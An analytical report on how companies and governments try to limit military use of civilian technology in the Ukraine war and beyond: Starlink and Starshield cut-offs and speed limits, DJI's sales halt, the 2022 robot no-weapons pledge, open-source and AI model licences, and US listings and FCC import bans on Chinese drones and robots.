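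The six-month forecast was therefore roughly right for a first substitute, though Russia may have needed a little longer. Russian crews may have used Rassvet before anyone reported it, and Ukrainian officials have a reason to stress the threat when asking for help. Ten months after the cut-off, Russia still has nothing comparable to the service it lost. There is little public evidence of how well its units managed in the spring and summer, so it is hard to say how much the substitutes reduced the damage.

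### Why cutting off a service differs from refusing a part

SpaceX can see each terminal's identity, location and speed while it is online, because the network needs this information to point its beams, whereas a company that sells a motor usually learns nothing more about it after the sale. SpaceX could therefore restrict terminals first by speed alone and then by identity. According to Shuster, its engineers wrote the software for the approved list in a day.

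Stockpiling doesn't help the user either. Russia could keep using chips it had bought before the invasion long after the export bans began, but any stockpiled terminals became useless as soon as SpaceX stopped accepting them. The operator can also correct mistakes, such as when a Ukrainian unit missed the deadline and still needed to register. An attack on a server, such as the one that interrupted Russia's 1001 firmware, gives the attacker no such control, and the disruption lasts only until the owner repairs the server.

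The no-fly zone that DJI offered Ukraine in 2022 would have grounded both armies' drones. SpaceX could cut off Russian forces without cutting off Ukraine's because Ukraine's government knew its own users and drew up a list of them. Without such a partner, a company can tell that a terminal is in a war zone but not which side is using it.

The power to cut off a service has no effect until the operator uses it. Russian use of Starlink terminals was reported in 2024, but SpaceX disconnected them only two years later, after the train attack and a personal appeal to Musk. The strikes of late 2025 and January 2026 all happened during that delay. A cut-off also works only while the customer has no good alternative, since SpaceX cannot disconnect a drone that connects through Rassvet, and each cut-off gives the customer a reason to build one.

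### The same switch against Ukraine

Ukraine depends on SpaceX far more than Russia did. Its army uses Starlink for command, artillery and ground robots, and its longer-range drones use Starshield, a version that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. On 14 October 2026, drones with Starshield terminals began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour.

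| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 October | Connection lost above about 160 km/h |
| 15 October | Threshold falls to 60–80 km/h |
| 16 October | Threshold rises again |
| 24 October | Ukraine's defence ministry says the limits are gone |
| 12 November | President Zelensky reports a limit of 161 km/h; SpaceX denies any change |

*How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) gives the dates up to 16 October, and *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports the end of the limits.

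*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites a count by the open-source project Oko Gora, in which recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. This is a better measure than any available for February, because it covers the kind of attack that the limit affected and has a baseline. But it covers only one day, when some crews may have kept their drones on the ground until they understood the problem. Crews that flew anyway lost drones, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth on the first night.

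The November limit mainly affected air defence. Interceptor drones that lose their link above 160 kilometres an hour can't catch Russia's jet-powered Gerans. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a Ukrainian official, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the more modest account of Rob Lee, an American analyst. Lee said that Russia was intercepting more of Ukraine's mid-range drones because they had to fly slower, and that the wider effect was still difficult to judge (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). Soldiers said the limit was still in place in mid-November, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026).

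It is unclear who gave the October order. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who trace it to the White House, while CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes it to Musk. Musk said the use of Starshield was up to the US government and accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks.

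Ukraine had faced such limits before. Musk restricted coverage during Ukraine's 2022 offensive in the Kherson region, and in August 2024 terminals stopped working when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. When an export licence is refused, the refusal usually takes effect at the next shipment and the buyer can still use existing stock, whereas Ukraine's crews learned of the October limit when their drones lost contact in flight.

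Kuragina estimates that Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network. The more realistic course is to combine several kinds of link and develop drones that need less contact with a pilot, which Russia also has an incentive to do.

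## Refusals to sell, no-weapons pledges, licence terms and blacklists

SpaceX could cut off Russian units because every Starlink terminal has to log on to SpaceX's network. A company that makes camera drones or robot dogs usually has no such control over a machine after a dealer sells it. Several makers have still tried to keep their products out of war by halting sales, signing a pledge or relying on licence terms. The US government has also restricted purchases of Chinese drones and robots, though mostly to protect itself and its industry.

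### DJI's halt to sales

On 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion, DJI (2022) announced that it would temporarily suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations in various countries. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes the company's explanation that it was making a statement about its principles, not about any country. A week earlier, DJI had said it was "unequivocally opposed" to attaching munitions to its drones, according to ZDNet's *DJI temporarily suspends operations in Russia and Ukraine*. DJI also said that its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use, and that it would drop any that did.

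The word "clearly" gave dealers a lot of discretion. A volunteer who bought three Mavics in a Warsaw shop didn't have to say where the drones were going, and the shop had little reason to ask. Ukrainian units soon turned to such indirect purchases.

Snake Island Institute combined data from volunteer fundraisers and found that the price they paid for a Mavic 3 rose roughly 12%, from about $2,600 at first to about $2,900 by mid-2022.

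The institute attributes the increase to DJI's halt, but other causes could explain some or all of it. Thousands of volunteers were looking for the same model at once, which would have raised its price anyway. Civilian flights to Ukraine had stopped, so the drones had to come overland. DJI also sold the Mavic 3 in several versions. At its launch in November 2021, the basic set cost $2,199 and a bundle with extra batteries cost $2,999, so a shift towards the bundle could produce a $300 rise without either price changing. Any prices converted from hryvnias at the official exchange rate would also look too high, because that rate was fixed that spring while dollars cost more on the street.

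A comparison with Mavic 3 prices in Poland or Germany over the same months would help to separate these causes. If the price there had risen by $200, the halt would account for only about $100 of the increase. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Even if the halt caused the whole 12% increase, that is small next to the 87% by which China raised its prices to Russia for goods under Western export controls. The price does not include the hours volunteers spent finding sellers or the cost of repairs without DJI's official service. Still, both armies kept getting Mavics, because DJI could stop its own sales in the two countries but its drones remained on sale in neighbouring countries.

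### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming robots. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes a year of discussion between the companies beforehand. Videos of robots that private individuals had turned into weapons were a more immediate reason for the letter. According to The Robot Report, Robert Playter, then the head of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that he was concerned about "makeshift efforts by individuals".

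In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, published by ANYbotics, the companies pledge not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They will review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They add that they do not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement.

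The letter doesn't define weaponisation and has no means of enforcement, such as someone to check compliance or a way to expel a signatory. It asks governments to prohibit misuse because the companies' commitment alone is not enough. A company that sells through resellers can also rely on the words "when possible" and say that it never knew the final customer.

Unitree had already used that defence. In August 2022, Russian media showed its Go1 robot dog with a rocket launcher on its back. Chen Li, a co-founder, said the robot was for civilian use only, and the company said it could not trace the machine's origin and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post. Two months later Unitree signed the letter.

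Unitree also blamed third parties for the armed robots that Chinese state television later showed in exercises with troops. Sun accepts this explanation, and there is no public evidence that Unitree fitted a weapon or helped anyone do so. If the explanation is true, Unitree has kept the first commitment, at least in a narrow sense.

It is harder to believe that Unitree kept its promise to review customers. North University of China made its purchase for "weapon science and technology" only two months after the letter. Even if the phrase was the name of a department, a supplier reviewing its customers' plans would have had reason to ask about it. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about its sales to universities with military links. There is no public record that it has dropped a reseller or refused a customer over military use.

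Unitree also told The Wire China that it has no business with military-affiliated parties. Yet the same article reports that since 2023 the US Army has agreed to buy four Unitree robot dogs from the company's American distributors and has set aside more than $60,000 for them. Unitree's statement can be true only if sales through distributors don't count, and the company reaches all its American customers through distributors.

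The other five signatories seem to have kept their word, since no comparable footage of their robots with troops has emerged. But this doesn't show that the letter changed their behaviour. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale had already banned the use of its robot dog Spot as a weapon, so it would probably have acted the same way without signing.

Checking customers is also easier for a company that sells few, expensive robots. Kharon puts the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot at $75,000, and the Los Angeles police acquired one in 2023 for a total of $277,918. Police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree robot, according to The Wire China. An officer there said that Boston Dynamics and others had a much better product, but the department could not afford it. Unitree sells its cheap robot dogs in large numbers, often through resellers, so it would have to spend far more on checks,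 relative to the price of each robot, than Boston Dynamics does.

### Companies that refuse to make the promise

Ghost Robotics, whose robot dogs American special forces use, did not sign the letter. In October 2021 another company had shown a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle at a US Army trade fair. Jiren Parikh, then Ghost Robotics' chief executive, said that his company did not make the weapons and would not tell government customers how to use its robots. He said it would instead limit who could buy them, selling only to the United States and allied governments.

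Parikh's approach is practical because a seller can check whether a buyer is an allied government more easily than what a stranger intends to do with a robot. It also suits Ghost Robotics' business. Martina reports that the company's first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs, and that LIG, a South Korean arms maker, bought 60% of the company in 2024 for $240 million. Ghost Robotics would lose some of its main customers if it made a no-weapons pledge, whereas Boston Dynamics sells mostly to industry.

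Foundation, the American maker of the two humanoids that carried supplies in Ukraine, also accepts military work, including weapons-related tests. It argues that machines should take over soldiers' most dangerous jobs. Boston Dynamics bases its position on the public's trust in robots that move among people. Both arguments can be sound, since a rifle on a robot dog may protect a soldier in a trench and still make people afraid of a similar robot that inspects a factory.

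### Why open-source licences allow military use

A software licence could forbid military use, but it would then not be open source by the usual standard. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out discrimination against any "field of endeavor". The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the widely used General Public License (GPL), also insists that anyone may run a program for any purpose.

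The GPL prevents anyone who passes a program on from adding further restrictions, partly on principle and partly out of practical necessity. A drone autopilot combines code from hundreds of contributors. If one of them barred use by armies, another use by oil companies and a third use in animal testing, few people could be sure they were allowed to use the whole program.

ArduPilot, the autopilot software used in Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian air bases, is licensed under the GPL. Its maintainers could add a no-weapons clause only with the consent of everyone who holds copyright in the code, including contributors who left years ago. Instead, they have adopted a code of conduct in which developers pledge not to knowingly help anyone weaponise systems that use ArduPilot. The pledge may stop a volunteer from answering a question about a bomb release, but an army can still download the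 program.

The GPL requires an arms maker that sells drones with a modified version of ArduPilot to offer the modified code to whoever receives the drones. If the customer is an army, the maker has to offer the code to the army but not to the public, so the licence doesn't force either side in Ukraine to show its improvements to the other.

PX4, the other main open-source autopilot, has an even more permissive licence that lets companies keep their changes secret. Its creator, Lorenz Meier, co-founded Auterion, which sells PX4-based products to armed forces. In 2025 it announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The two projects take opposite positions on weapons, but their licences leave armies about equally free to use the software.

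Some developers of AI models restrict military use. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models prohibited military applications. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about adapting an early Llama model for military intelligence work. After Reuters reported on it that November, Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the researchers already had their own copy, which Meta could not switch off. Within days Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, though the restriction still applied to China's army.

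The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under terms that forbade military use "in any way". A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which contains no such restriction. The Chinese army has since requested DeepSeek models in its tenders. Even under the earlier terms, DeepSeek would have been very unlikely to sue its own country's army.

Courts can enforce the conditions of a free licence. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled for Robert Jacobsen, who had written free software for model railways, against a company that had used his files without the credit the licence required. But no court appears to have enforced a ban on military use against an army or its supplier. To sue, the owner would have to discover the use, which in the Llama case happened only because the researchers published a paper, and then find a court with power over the user. By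 that time the program would already be in use.

### The Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Unitree's listing dates from June 2026, but Sun gives February, when the department briefly published an earlier version. Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026) reports that this version appeared on the morning of 13 February and vanished the same day without explanation. Kharon confirms that Unitree was on it. The department released a valid list on 8 June, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

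A company can be on the US list of Chinese military companies without supplying the Chinese army. The list also covers companies with ownership or other links to certain state bodies, and those that take part in government programmes to combine civilian and military industry. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds for listing Unitree. One is indirect ownership by, and affiliation with, the agency that manages China's state enterprises. The other is state help through the title of "Little Giant", which the industry ministry awards to promising smaller companies. The entry does not mention armed robots or exercises. The notice lists RoboSense, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, for a link to the army itself.

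The listing therefore adds no evidence that Unitree supplied Chinese troops. The department may know more than it published, but its stated grounds would also apply to many Chinese technology companies whose products have never appeared in a military parade.

For years the list mainly damaged reputations. It now also triggers limits on what the Pentagon may buy, and other agencies have added their own measures.

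| Date | American measure | Effect on Chinese robots |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Communications regulator lists foreign-made drones and key parts | New models can't get approval for sale |
| 13 February 2026 | Pentagon publishes and withdraws a list with Unitree | None in law |
| 8 June 2026 | Pentagon releases the valid list | Unitree becomes a listed company |
| 30 June 2026 | Contract ban begins | Pentagon can't sign contracts with listed companies |
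| 28 July 2026 | Regulator lists foreign-made advanced robots | New models can't get approval for sale |
| 30 June 2027 | Product ban begins | Pentagon can't buy listed companies' goods from others |

The 2027 product ban matters more for Unitree, because the US Army has bought Unitree's robots through independent distributors, which the contract ban doesn't cover. The product ban exempts components, so it would still let the Pentagon buy an American robot with a Unitree motor, though other laws already restrict Chinese parts in military drones.

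Martina notes that the listing falls short of a sanction. It doesn't freeze Unitree's money or stop American companies from selling it chips. It also didn't deter investors, who by August valued the company at about $9 billion ahead of its stock market debut in Shanghai.

### Import bans on new drones and robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most devices that send radio signals before they can be sold in the United States. It refuses new approvals for equipment on its "Covered List", which names products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC's *Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) and UAS Critical Components Produced Abroad* (2025) added all foreign-made drones to that list, along with foreign-made motors, batteries, flight controllers and other key parts. The rule therefore applies to French drones as well as Chinese ones.

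The regulator later exempted toy drones, models that the government approves individually and, until the start of 2028, drones that the Pentagon has vetted or that meet the "Buy American" standard. In July 2026, the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) extended the ban to walking robots and other advanced robots, unless the Pentagon clears them.

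Neither measure applies to older products. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Unitree told investors three days after the July decision that its existing main models remained authorised for sale. This may change for drones. Pillsbury, an American law firm, describes a separate FCC proposal to stop imports and sales of "military-grade" foreign models that already have approval.

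The official reasons concern the United States itself. The decision on drones warns that foreign drones could be used to spy on Americans or to attack crowds at events such as the World Cup. It also says a foreign maker could disable drones through software updates, the same power that makes a firmware lock work. The decision on robots adds that someone abroad could take control of the robots. Both decisions argue that the country needs its own factories.

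None of these measures prevents the Chinese army from buying a Go2 in Hangzhou, where American procurement rules and FCC approvals don't apply. They mainly limit what Americans, including the US armed forces, can buy. In a waiver request, the US Army called a Unitree robot "highly applicable and effective" for its research. Alex Robey, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Wire China that academic laboratories could not reasonably afford any American alternative. When newer Chinese models are barred, these users will have to keep older ones or pay more.

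The bans could still affect China's army indirectly. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that every Unitree sale in the United States strengthens Chinese industry and, through it, the army. Unitree's founder said in 2025 that half of its sales came from abroad. Losing a large market could leave the company with less money for development and higher costs per robot, and the army would eventually pay more. But the share of sales that comes from the United States is unclear, and the older models still earn money there. A company that loses foreign customers may also look harder for buyers at home, including universities that do weapons research.

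So far, these measures have most clearly affected the American military. China tightened its licence reviews in August 2026, partly in response to them, and the stricter reviews also cover parts for drone makers that supply the Pentagon.
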